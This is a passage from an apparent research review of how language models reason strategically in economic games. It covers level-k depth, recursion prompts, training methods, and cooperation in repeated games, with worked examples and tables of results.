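Other studies in the review suggest that capacity and judgement are separate skills. Gill and Prowse found in 2016 that people with high cognitive scores responded better to differences in their opponents' ability. In a 2025 study, Gill and colleagues found that higher cognitive ability moved choices towards 0. They also found that people with better judgement chose lower numbers on average than people with poor judgement, but were less inclined to choose 0 itself.

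The evidence suggests that the stronger language models' depth of reasoning is limited more by their beliefs about opponents than by the computation that further steps require. These models carry out many steps when told the opponent's level. With the same settings, they choose the equilibrium against experts but play at level 2 or 3 against humans. Some also write out deeper steps and then make a shallower choice. Computation or capacity seems more likely to limit the smaller models, and perhaps Gemma 4 at levels 9 and 10.

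If this is right, raising the effort setting should deepen a model's play only when the model expects its opponent to reason more deeply than it currently can itself. A model that stops at level 2 because it is playing humans should stay there. Researchers could test this by varying the effort setting and the opponent's description together, and could borrow Alaoui and Penta's design by changing the bonus in the prompt. The models in these experiments had no real stakes, which Dolan (2026) lists among the limits of the study by Alekseenko and colleagues in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*. It is unclear whether a language model would respond to a larger hypothetical bonus as people respond to money.

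### Why greater depth can lose

In a beauty contest against people, the extra steps can make a player's guess worse. If the others average 37, roughly the average in Nagel's first round, the target is two-thirds of that, or 24.7. The table shows how far each level's number would be from the target, ignoring the player's own small effect on the average.

| Level | Number | Distance from 24.7 |
|---|---|---|
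| 0 | 50 | 25.3 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.7 |

Level 2 comes much closer to the target than level 5, and even level 1 comes closer than level 3. Among the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would have come closest on average, and Llama 4 Maverick, which had the lowest average, would have been furthest away. Alekseenko and colleagues call the models more sophisticated than people because the models' numbers are closer to the equilibrium, but in this contest the model closest to the equilibrium would usually have lost.

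The best depth could be different against other models. If a group averaged 16.2, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in this contest, the target would be 10.8 and level 4 would come closest.

In the 11–20 game, a player who reasons too deeply can earn less with each extra level. Against the Tel Aviv students, a level-3 request for 17 would earn an average of 23 shekels, because 30% of the students asked for 18. A level-4 request for 16 would earn 22.4, and a level-5 request for 15 would earn 19 at most, which is less than the 20 shekels a player can guarantee without thinking about the opponent.

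The two-player beauty contest is an exception, because 0 can never lose there. In tests by Alekseenko and colleagues, none of the five models identified this, and their average guesses against economics students ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. In one answer, GPT-4o mini reasoned that students might choose around 50, that some would go lower, and that 22 was therefore a good choice. These assumptions about the students were plausible but unnecessary, and longer reasoning about them would not have helped unless it led the model to notice that 0 can never lose.

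Most experiments pit language models against each other, so they can't show how well a model judges people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) instead tests strategic decisions using records of people playing the two-thirds contest on MobLab, a platform for economic games. A model that reasons too deeply for its human opponents would lose points in such a test.

But people may play differently when they know they face a model. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which the same people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. Those with high strategic ability accounted for most of the difference. A model that based its choice on records of people playing each other would then choose too high a number, because its human opponents would choose lower numbers against it.

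## Prompts and training that spell out the recursion

With a recursion prompt, the researcher decides how many levels the model works through. The prompt uses more compute, but it also organises the reasoning and builds in an assumption about how deeply the opponent reasons. Any of these three could improve the result.

### How K-Level Reasoning works

Zhang and colleagues' program for K-Level Reasoning is a function that calls itself. At K=1, the language model is given the state of the game and a player's own past moves, and picks a move for that player. At any higher K, the program first runs the same function at K−1 for every other player, then gives the predicted moves to the model in a final call to pick the reply. A K=1 player doesn't predict anyone else's moves, so K=2 corresponds roughly to level 1 and K=3 to level 2.

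Suppose Alex plays against Bob, Cindy, David and Eric at K=3. To predict Bob's move, the program asks the model to choose as Alex, Cindy, David and Eric would at K=1, each with that player's own public history. In another call, it gives the model those four numbers and Bob's history and asks it to choose as Bob would at K=2. It does the same for Cindy, David and Eric. In the final call, it gives the model Alex's history and the four K=2 predictions and asks for Alex's number.

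Every call opens a new session, and only the predicted moves are passed to the next call, so a simulated Bob has no access to Alex's reasoning.

With n players, the number of calls C grows as

C(K) = 1 + (n − 1) × C(K − 1), with C(1) = 1

Five players need 5 calls at K=2, 21 at K=3 and 85 at K=4, while two players need only K calls. Larger groups repeat many calls, because the K=1 call for Cindy is the same whether it helps to predict Bob or David. A program that stored and reused each answer would need 10 calls at K=3 and 15 at K=4 for five players.

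### What the program changed

Zhang and colleagues tested K-Level Reasoning mainly on GPT-4. In their main game, five players chose whole numbers from 1 to 100 over ten rounds, and the number closest to 0.8 times the average won. One player used the method under test, and its four opponents all used another method. The table compares K-Level Reasoning with four simpler methods. In the prediction prompt, the model predicts its opponents' moves before it chooses, without simulating each opponent separately. In Self-Refine, the model comments on its own answer and then revises it.

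| Method | First-round depth | Average win rate | Tokens written per game | All tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.25 | 0.16 | 100 | 14,900 |
| Chain of thought | 1.25 | 0.42 | 1,800 | 25,100 |
| Prediction prompt | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1,300 | 32,100 |
| Self-Refine | 0.89 | 0.37 | 6,900 | 152,400 |
| K-Level Reasoning, K=2 | 1.18 | 0.65 | 1,600 | 124,900 |
| K-Level Reasoning, K=3 | 1.89 | – | – | – |

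Zhang and colleagues emphasise the rise in depth from 0.25 to 1.89, but an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt already reached 1.25, slightly more than K=2. The rest of the rise follows almost mechanically from the program, which set the number of layers, and GPT-4 took about one step per layer. Direct answers averaged about 47, K=2 answers 38.4 and K=3 answers 32.8, so each layer lowered the average by 15% to 20%, or roughly one multiplication by 0.8.

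They also compare the 1.89 with a depth of 1.91 for newspaper readers, who played with a multiplier of two-thirds. Each level of reasoning lowers the guess by less when the multiplier is 0.8, so the estimate is more sensitive to the anchor. If GPT-4 expected players who don't reason to average 45 instead of 50, that alone would account for almost half a level.

K=2 won far more often than chain of thought, although its first-round depth was about the same. Its predictions of the average were also more accurate than the prediction prompt's from the first round on. The program seems to have improved GPT-4's predictions of its opponents more than the depth of its reasoning.

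K=2 produced slightly fewer output tokens than chain of thought, so extra writing does not explain its advantage. Nearly all its additional tokens came from rereading the rules and the history in each new session. Self-Refine used more input and output tokens and won less often. This is a partial control, since it shows that using more tokens is not enough by itself. But Self-Refine does not involve considering the game from an opponent's position, so it differs from K-Level Reasoning in content as well as structure. The comparison also leaves out K=3, which needs about four times as many calls as K=2.

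The program also had an advantage in games where its opponents were copies of GPT-4 that answered directly, because at K=2 it simulates opponents in exactly that way. K=2 won 82% of rounds in those games. Games against six scripted opponents, such as players who always chose 40, test whether the method works without this advantage. K=2 won 65% of those rounds on average, compared with 46% for Self-Refine and 39% for chain of thought. Its lead was largest when the opponents repeated the previous round's target, and it disappeared when the script added random noise to that target.

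The benefit also depended on the model. Against the same scripts, K=2 raised the average win rate from 0.13 to 0.18 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.26 to 0.65 for GPT-4. A beauty-contest experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that chain-of-thought prompts did not move models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters towards the equilibrium over five rounds.

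In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the program made GPT-4 defect more often at higher K. Depth can't explain this, because a single best response already leads to defection. Against a K=1 player, who always cooperated, GPT-4 defected in three of ten games at K=2, nine at K=3 and all ten at K=4. The further layers may have made the prompt sound more competitive.

### Why one step ahead beats two

Zhang and colleagues also compared K=2 with K=3 against two kinds of opponent.

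| Opponents | Win rate at K=2 | Win rate at K=3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| K=2 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The first-round numbers show why the best depth changes. If four direct players choose 47 and a K=2 player chooses 38.4, the target is about 36, so the K=2 player misses by 2. If a K=3 player chooses 32.8 instead, the target is slightly lower and the player misses by almost 3. Both are closer to the target than their opponents, but the K=3 player has less room for error if an opponent chooses a lower number.

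Against four K=2 players who choose 38.4, the target is about 30. The K=3 player misses it by 3 and the others miss it by almost 9, while another K=2 player would only tie. In each case, the best depth is one step beyond the opponents, as level-k reasoning implies. The survival auction, in which players bid for water over ten days, gave a similar result. Going from K=2 to K=3 made no difference against direct players, but increased survival against K=2 players from 6.8 to 8.3 days.

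These results are only suggestive. Each win rate appears to come from ten games of ten rounds, so the differences of 0.05 and 0.08 are each about one standard error. Zhang and colleagues tested whether K-Level Reasoning beat the simpler methods by more than chance, but did not run the same test on K=2 and K=3. They also chose K themselves. An agent facing unfamiliar opponents would first have to estimate their reasoning level, and the program has no step for that.

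### Agents built on hypergames

A hypergame models a conflict in which each player may see the game differently and have a view of how the other player sees it. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses this idea to build agents for the two-player beauty contest. The agent predicts the opponent's number and explains the prediction, counts the nested beliefs in its explanation, and then chooses its own number in response to the prediction. The design imposes only one layer of prediction, so any deeper reasoning must come from the model.

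They reworded the rules to make published analyses harder to recall, and ran 25 rounds with each of four standard models.

| Player | Average number | Depth from the number | Nested beliefs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.84 | – |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.45 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
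| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

The models reported almost the same number of nested beliefs, yet their estimated depths ranged from 1.3 to 3.7. The usual formula, which counts steps of two-thirds, is misleading in this game because a player's own number makes up half of the average. She hits the target exactly by naming half of her opponent's number. Counted in halves, GPT-4o's choice of 11.2 is 2.2 steps from 50. None of the models chose 0, which can't lose with two players, although about 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals did.

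This experiment had no version with a plain prompt, so it can't show whether the structure helped. A follow-up, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), added one. It used Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to compare agents that choose a number in one call with agents that predict the opponent's number in one call and respond to it in another. Some prompts also gave the agent a role, such as student or expert. Other prompts had the agent answer three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person should do.

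The extra call made Sonnet less likely to choose 0, the number that can't lose. Across six versions of the prompt, Sonnet chose 0 in 15% of answers with one call and 2% with two. When the prompt included the three questions and no role, it chose 0 in 52% and 8% of answers, respectively. The two-call agents also wrote about twice as many tokens with that prompt, so a shortage of compute can't explain the gap. The two-call design may have led Sonnet to focus on undercutting a predicted number, although finding 0 requires no prediction.

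The aim of the study was to reproduce human choices rather than to win. The number of calls had no significant effect on how closely the agents matched people's average depth, but the two-call agents better reproduced the difference between students and experts.

Trencsenyi and colleagues then disguised the game by moving the range to 100–200. The two-call agents gave valid answers less often than the one-call agents, and Sonnet gave them less often than Haiku. The researchers suspect that Sonnet, the larger model, had overfitted to the familiar game. But if the multiplier was still two-thirds, the recursion could have produced invalid answers. Two-thirds of the midpoint, 150, is 100, the lowest number allowed. An agent that expects the others to choose 100 and takes two-thirds again gets 67, which is out of range.

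### Algorithms that reply to earlier levels

Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, moved even more of the reasoning out of the model. They used Llama-2-70B, an older standard model, and began with the moves it chose when given only a description of the game. To build the next level, a program told the model that its opponent would probably play a particular move from an earlier level and asked for a reply. In two of the algorithms, the program also calculated what each reply would earn against earlier moves and kept the most successful replies. The result was a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move.

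The algorithms differ in which earlier moves the model replies to. One uses only the previous level, another uses all earlier levels equally, and a third uses the equilibrium of the moves collected so far. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies, which measures how much a player could gain by deviating from them and is 0 in equilibrium.

| Game | Previous level | All earlier levels | Equilibrium of earlier moves |
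|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–20 game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

In Colonel Blotto, players divide troops between battlefields and try to win more fields than the opponent. In the tennis coach game, each coach decides the order in which four players of different ability will compete. In both games, the algorithm that replied only to the previous level produced strategies that cycled. Each level beat the one before it but could lose to an earlier one, so adding levels only moved the strategies further around the cycle. The cycle repeated every three levels in Colonel Blotto and every four in the tennis game. At its peaks, this algorithm earned the highest payoffs of the three, but its strategies were also the easiest to exploit.

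The zeros for the 11–20 game are surprising. Kempinski and colleagues report that all three algorithms settled within two rounds, but this game's levels also run in a cycle, so an algorithm that replies only to the previous level shouldn't have settled.

The model did not have to estimate how deeply its opponent would reason, because the prompt named the opponent's likely move. When chain-of-thought prompting left the recursion to the model, adding a second level did not significantly improve its results in Colonel Blotto. But the chain-of-thought version also lacked the payoff calculations and the repeated rounds of replies, so the comparison doesn't match compute or show which part of the algorithms helped. A fairer control would have the model propose the same number of moves without any information about the opponent, then use the same calculator to choose among them.

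Kempinski and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the equilibrium algorithm eventually finds the equilibrium of the whole game. The proof requires only that the model has some chance of proposing each move. Proposing moves at random would also meet that condition, so the guarantee comes from the equilibrium calculation, not the model's reasoning.

### Training a model to reason about the other player

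He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, built recursion into training. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two-player games where the players take turns. At every turn, the model fills in a template with four main parts:

- what the opponent intended by its last move
- what the opponent predicts the model will do now
- what the model intends
- what the model predicts the opponent will do next.

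The deepest belief is the opponent's prediction of the model's move, so the template fixes the depth instead of increasing it during training.

Two copies of the model learn different roles in the game and fill in the same template, so the program can check one copy's beliefs against what the other wrote. The program compares the intention a copy attributed to its opponent with the intention the opponent stated, the prediction it attributed to the opponent with the opponent's actual prediction, and its own prediction with the opponent's next move. The untrained model scores how closely each pair matches, from 0 to 1, and the average is the belief score.

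The program samples two answers at each turn and rewards the one with the higher belief score. It combines this with the result of the game:

A = A(game) + 0.2 × A(belief)

A(game) measures how much better than average the player did from that turn on, and A(belief) measures how the answer's belief score compares with the other sample's.

He and colleagues trained separate agents on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card betting game) and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players rely on hints because they can't see their own cards. They then tested the agents on a harder game of each kind. MARSHAL, the most comparable alternative, trains a model of the same size by having it play against itself, without a belief score. In the table, each score for a competitive game is the average of the agent's results when playing first and when playing second.

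| Game | Qwen3-4B | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, weaker opponent | 67 | 78 | 86 | 89 |
| Tic-tac-toe, stronger opponent | 68 | 79 | 75 | 85 |
| Kuhn poker | 70 | 74 | 92 | 82 |
| Small Hanabi | 58 | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Connect Four, stronger opponent (new) | 61 | 69 | 73 | 85 |
| Leduc poker (new) | 59 | 68 | 68 | 88 |
| Larger Hanabi (new) | 56 | 66 | 69 | 73 |

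Average scores were about 25% higher than the untrained model's in the games used for training and 19% higher in the new ones. The lead over MARSHAL was large in Kuhn poker but small in the new games, which suggests that most of what transferred could also be learned without the belief score.

In small Hanabi, He and colleagues trained a version with the same template but without the belief score, and it did not improve on the baselines. This is good evidence that writing out the recursion was not enough. However, the full version also used extra samples and judgements during training, so the two versions did not receive the same compute.

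Longer answers probably don't explain the gains, because the prompt includes an instruction to be concise and the training penalises answers of more than 2,048 tokens. The trained model's reasoning can still be inefficient. In a tic-tac-toe example from the paper, it can win at once by completing a row, but it spends several paragraphs on other squares and on whether the opponent could still respond.

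It is less clear that the model learned to reason about opponents. In both poker games, the opponent plays the equilibrium or something very close to it, so a player has almost nothing to exploit and can improve only by making fewer mistakes. The belief score can also conflict with good play. When He and colleagues raised its weight from 0.2 to 0.3 in small Hanabi, the final score fell from 2.37 to 1.81 out of 4. Two copies rewarded for predicting each other may also learn to be predictable, which helps in Hanabi but could hurt them in poker.

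### Separating structure from compute

None of these experiments compares the recursive method with a plain prompt that gets the same compute, so that only the structure differs. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) makes a related criticism of Game of Thoughts, the hypergame agents and MARSHAL, saying that they examine whether models reason strategically but don't isolate how. It suggests varying the feedback players receive and how strongly their payoffs depend on each other.

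The evidence on recursion prompts also comes mostly from standard models. In the closest test on current reasoning models, by Zhang and Sarkar, three of the four models usually replied correctly in a single answer once they knew their opponent's level. Models like these don't need an outside program to carry out the steps. A program could still change their play by supplying an assumption about how deeply the opponent will reason, but a sentence in the prompt could do the same.

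In the coordination game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), one prompt tells the model to think step by step, and another tells it to think step by step about what the other player will do, given what each knows about the other. If the answers are about equally long, the difference in results between these prompts shows the effect of mentioning the other player.

Researchers would also need to count invalid answers, because a template that only helps a model answer in the right format could appear to improve its strategy. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examines 1,855 games with seven leading models and identifies response validity and prompt framing as the main measurement problems.

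A compute-matched test could use the 11–20 game with changed numbers. At K=3, the recursion program makes three calls in a two-player game. One control would also make three calls, with the same token limit, but use them to draft, check and revise an answer. Another would run the recursion program but replace its predictions with random requests. A third would make a single call that states the predicted request and has the combined token limit of the three calls.

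If drafting and revising worked as well as the recursion program, extra compute would be enough to explain the gain. If the single call worked as well but revising did not, the gain would come from having the prediction, regardless of how the researchers obtained it. The opponents' levels should vary too, because a program fixed at K=3 has an advantage whenever its opponents play at K=2.

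## Repeated games and awareness that the other player learns

When the same people play several rounds of a game, each can see what the others did and adjust. Suppose the other players in a two-thirds beauty contest averaged 37 in the last round, and each will now name two-thirds of that average, 24.7. A player who only reacts to the past expects the average to be 37 again, so she also names 24.7 and ties with everyone else. A player who predicts how the others will adapt expects an average of 24.7, names two-thirds of it, 16.4, and wins.

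A player can also try to steer the others by choosing a number for its effect on later rounds. With eleven players, naming 100 instead of 16.4 would raise the average from 23.9 to 31.5, and the others would name 21.0 instead of 15.9 in the next round. But she would lose the current round and gain nothing in the next, because players who name 15.9 are as easy to beat as players who name 21.0.

A player gains more from steering in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The tit-for-tat strategy starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 14 points. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 32, because her cooperation keeps the opponent cooperating.

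Learning awareness includes predicting how an opponent will learn and steering that learning, which researchers call "opponent shaping". Tit-for-tat is the simplest opponent to test against, since it responds to earlier moves but, unlike a learning opponent, never changes its rule.

A single choice is poor evidence that a player is aware that the others learn. The winning number, 16.4, is two steps below the last average. Nagel's students usually chose at that depth too, but they may only have been adjusting to their own last result. A better test keeps the record of past rounds the same and changes how the others will respond to it. If they will repeat their last numbers, a player should name 24.7, and if they will each take two-thirds of the average, she should name 16.4. GENSTRAT could not test this because it used single deals without memory, nor could experiments in which models inferred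 a fixed opponent's level from its past moves.

### Predicting the next move and using the prediction

A language model may predict an opponent's move correctly but fail to act on it. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. Each prompt included the record of earlier rounds, and the models answered with one token, so they could not write out their reasoning first. They did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, but poorly in games that required coordination.

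In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. When told exactly what the opponent would do, GPT-4 defected in every round, which was the most profitable reply because the opponent's later moves did not depend on GPT-4's. Its refusal to cooperate may therefore not mean that it failed to notice the change in the opponent's behavior. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in the third round.

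The coordination failure is more informative. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options, as people often do. GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but did not match them. It coordinated better when it was prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The journal version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, adds games against people.

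The improvement probably came from the content of the prediction, since a prediction adds only a few tokens. *Position* (2024), a critique of the usual tests of whether models understand other minds, uses a similar prompt that states the model's prediction and then asks for its move. It scores a model's predictions separately from how well the model adapts its play.

Writing out longer reasoning also seems to help a model identify its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) analyses 250 repeated games, 50 against each of five opponents. The prompt contained all the information the model needed to identify the opponent, but its guess before reasoning was almost always inadequate. Writing out its reasoning generally improved that guess and made the model more likely to choose the best action. The study compares one model with itself at the same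 decision, so differences in training can't explain the improvement.

The model reviewed the history, formed and checked a hypothesis about the opponent, and calculated expected payoffs. It generally stated its beliefs about the opponent before committing to cooperate or defect, which is the order we would expect if the reasoning led to the choice. When the opponent was hard to identify, however, the model spent some of the extra tokens retelling the history at the expense of the other steps, and this got worse as the rounds went on.

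These results concern identifying the opponent's strategy, which is only part of learning awareness. Two of the five opponents always cooperated or always defected, so a model could identify them without considering the effect of its own moves.

### Tournaments with an uncertain end

A player has more reason to consider an opponent's response when the game is likely to continue. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this likelihood across seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with the payoffs given above. Most tournaments started with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and the more successful strategies received more copies in the next phase.

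After each round, a match ended with probability p, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, a player who always cooperates earns 3/p points on average, and one who always defects earns 5 + (1 − p)/p. The table compares these averages, which ignore the limit of 30 rounds, with how often the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
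|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated more when the incentives to cooperate were stronger, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when they were weakest. GPT-4o mini had been eliminated by the third phase of the 75% tournament, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers and GPT-4o mini can't, so inference compute might explain the contrast. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older standard model, also cooperated less, dropping from 63% to 47% when the probability rose from 10% to 25%, while GPT-3.5 stayed at about 80%. So the companies' models seem to have differed in this way before reasoning models appeared. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

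The prompt required a short explanation before every move, which produced 31,949 rationales. Two other language models, from Google and Anthropic, coded a random tenth of them for whether they mentioned how long the game might last and whether they modelled the opponent. Where the coders agreed, about three-quarters of both companies' rationales modelled the opponent.

That figure depends on a loose definition. The Google coder required a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat". The Anthropic coder also accepted any reasoning that referred to the opponent's past moves, even if the model might only have been reacting to them. Neither definition required a model to consider how the opponent would respond to its next move.

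One rationale in Payne and Alloui-Cros shows why this matters. A Gemini model was playing against generous tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move but forgives a defection one time in ten. In the fourth round, with a 25% chance that the game would end, Gemini noted that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once. It judged that the opponent was likely to defect again, so it defected too.

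Generous tit-for-tat defects only after the other player has defected, so Gemini had provoked both defections. If Gemini had also defected in the third round, cooperating from then on would have earned it about 9.3 points over the rest of the match, compared with 5.6 for continued defection. Three rounds weren't enough to establish the opponent's rule, but the moves were consistent with an opponent copying Gemini. Gemini's rationale would count as opponent modelling under the looser definition, though it treats the opponent's behaviour as unrelated to Gemini's.

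Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales influenced the models' decisions. In the 25% tournaments, for example, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of decisions where it mentioned the game's length and 81.6% where it did not. This fits their view, but Gemini may have mentioned the length more often when it was already inclined to defect. The counts are also inconsistent. One table implies that 95% of Gemini's rationales and 76% of OpenAI's mentioned the game's length, while another implies 70% and 58%.

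Working out an opponent's strategy in this game takes little computation. One of the classic strategies was a small program that used Bayes' theorem to estimate which of four simple strategies its opponent was using, then played the best response. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, this program grew from two copies to seven, more than any other agent.

### Contributions that do not decline

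In a public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6, but the group as a whole gains 0.6. People tend to contribute about half their tokens at first and then less each round.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of this game and compared them with 96 people in St. Gallen. Teo used six sizes of model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varied the wording, temperature and other settings. The table shows the average change in contributions across all these settings and the final contributions of the instruction-tuned models under neutral wording.

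| Players | Change per round (tokens) | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | +0.24 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | +0.13 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | +0.19 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | +0.13 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | +0.16 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | +0.15 | 8.0 |
| People | −0.91 | 3.0 |

Contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every size. In another test, the models were told in the prompt that the current round was the last. A player who cares only about her own payoff would then contribute nothing, and people usually cut back somewhat. The 32B model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature.

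When the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round instead of a fixed end, the instruction-tuned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more, while the smaller models contributed about the same either way. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and keep to it, without updating their beliefs or working backwards from the end.

The study can't show what extra inference compute would add, because Qwen 2.5 models are standard models and Teo's prompts asked for only a number. Teo cites Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models, in which leading models did defect in the last round of a finite game. Teo attributes the difference to model size, but the leading models may also have reasoned more before answering.

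Flat contributions are weaker evidence of a fixed level than Teo suggests. Players at level 1 and above all contribute nothing in a single round of this game, so a positive contribution doesn't correspond to any particular depth. Players can also respond to one another while their contributions stay flat. In a separate test, Teo told the models what the others would contribute on average, and the 32B model added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Four players who respond this way, each contributing 3.2 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average from the previous round, could stay at 8 tokens forever.

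Nor would a far-sighted player necessarily contribute to encourage the others. Suppose each of the others adds s tokens for every extra token in the average she sees. One extra token from the player raises that average by a third, so the three others together add s tokens in the next round. They then respond to each other's increases, and the total over all later rounds is

s / (1 − 2s/3)

With s at 0.6, the total is one token, so the player who gave up 0.6 gets back only 0.4. Steering is profitable only if s is above 0.75, so against people whose s is in the usual range, a selfish player who knows that others learn would contribute nothing from the start.

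Punishment gives players a more direct way to influence each other. One version of the game added a stage in which a player could spend one token to take three from another. This raised people's last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but the models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models tended to punish those who had contributed more, which would discourage contributions if the others learned from it. Only the 32B model clearly punished low contributors. Teo treats these results with caution, partly because the program recorded a zero for any punishment it could not read.

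### Does less cooperation mean deeper reasoning?

Several comparisons suggest that reasoning models cooperate less than standard ones. Li and Shirado (2025) found this in six economic games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models also enforced norms less, and groups with more of them earned less over repeated play. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how memory affects cooperation, interprets such findings to mean that reasoning changes a model's strategic style.

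But lower cooperation is not a reliable sign of depth. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a level-0 player uses tit-for-tat. A level-1 player's best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. A level-2 player expects that defection, so she defects from the ninth round on and earns 30 points, instead of the 28 she would earn by waiting until the tenth. Each higher level starts defecting one round earlier, so a level-10 player defects throughout.

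A player who ignores the future also defects in every round, so constant defection can result from ten steps of reasoning or only one. The round in which cooperation stops is more informative than the overall cooperation rate. A model that cooperates until the ninth round has probably thought about how its opponent will respond.

Lower group earnings don't settle the question either. If all players are selfish and work backwards from a known end, they contribute nothing and earn as little as short-sighted players. Li and Shirado describe the reasoning models as putting individual rationality first, which fits both kinds of player.

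*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes a similar distinction in games without a fixed end. It argues that agents who consider only the immediate payoff should generally fail to sustain cooperation, while agents who infer the opponent's strategy and compare long-term plans should succeed. The paper proves that agents who update their beliefs and eventually learn to best-respond will approach equilibrium play. Because this result concerns the long run, it doesn't establish how much reasoning an agent needs before each move.

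One test of foresight is to change the probability that the game continues, which is the strongest influence on people's cooperation in repeated games. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models cooperated often but hardly changed their behaviour when this probability changed. Gemini's behaviour in the tournaments shows that not all language models are this insensitive.

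Changing one model's effort setting gives different results from comparing models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tells models how similar their opponent is to them before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its formal model predicts a switch from defecting to cooperating at 50% similarity with the standard payoffs, at 20% if the payoff for mutual cooperation is 5, and at 10% if it is 10.

They ran Gemini at four effort settings and found much the same pattern at each, though the switch was gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort. More reasoning seems to have made Gemini apply the same rule more consistently without making it less cooperative overall. The lower cooperation of reasoning models may therefore come more from their training than from the tokens they generate, but the evidence covers only one family of models, in a game that does not test how an opponent learns.

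### Opponent shaping learned through training

Research on opponent shaping began with small programs trained by reinforcement learning. Two such programs usually end up defecting against each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as given. LOLA instead raises

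V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, which depends on how player 1 behaves. Two LOLA players can learn tit-for-tat. But the method assumes that each player knows the other's learning rule, and it looks only one learning step ahead.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) brought shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. The paper used two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, one as an ordinary learner and the other as the shaper.

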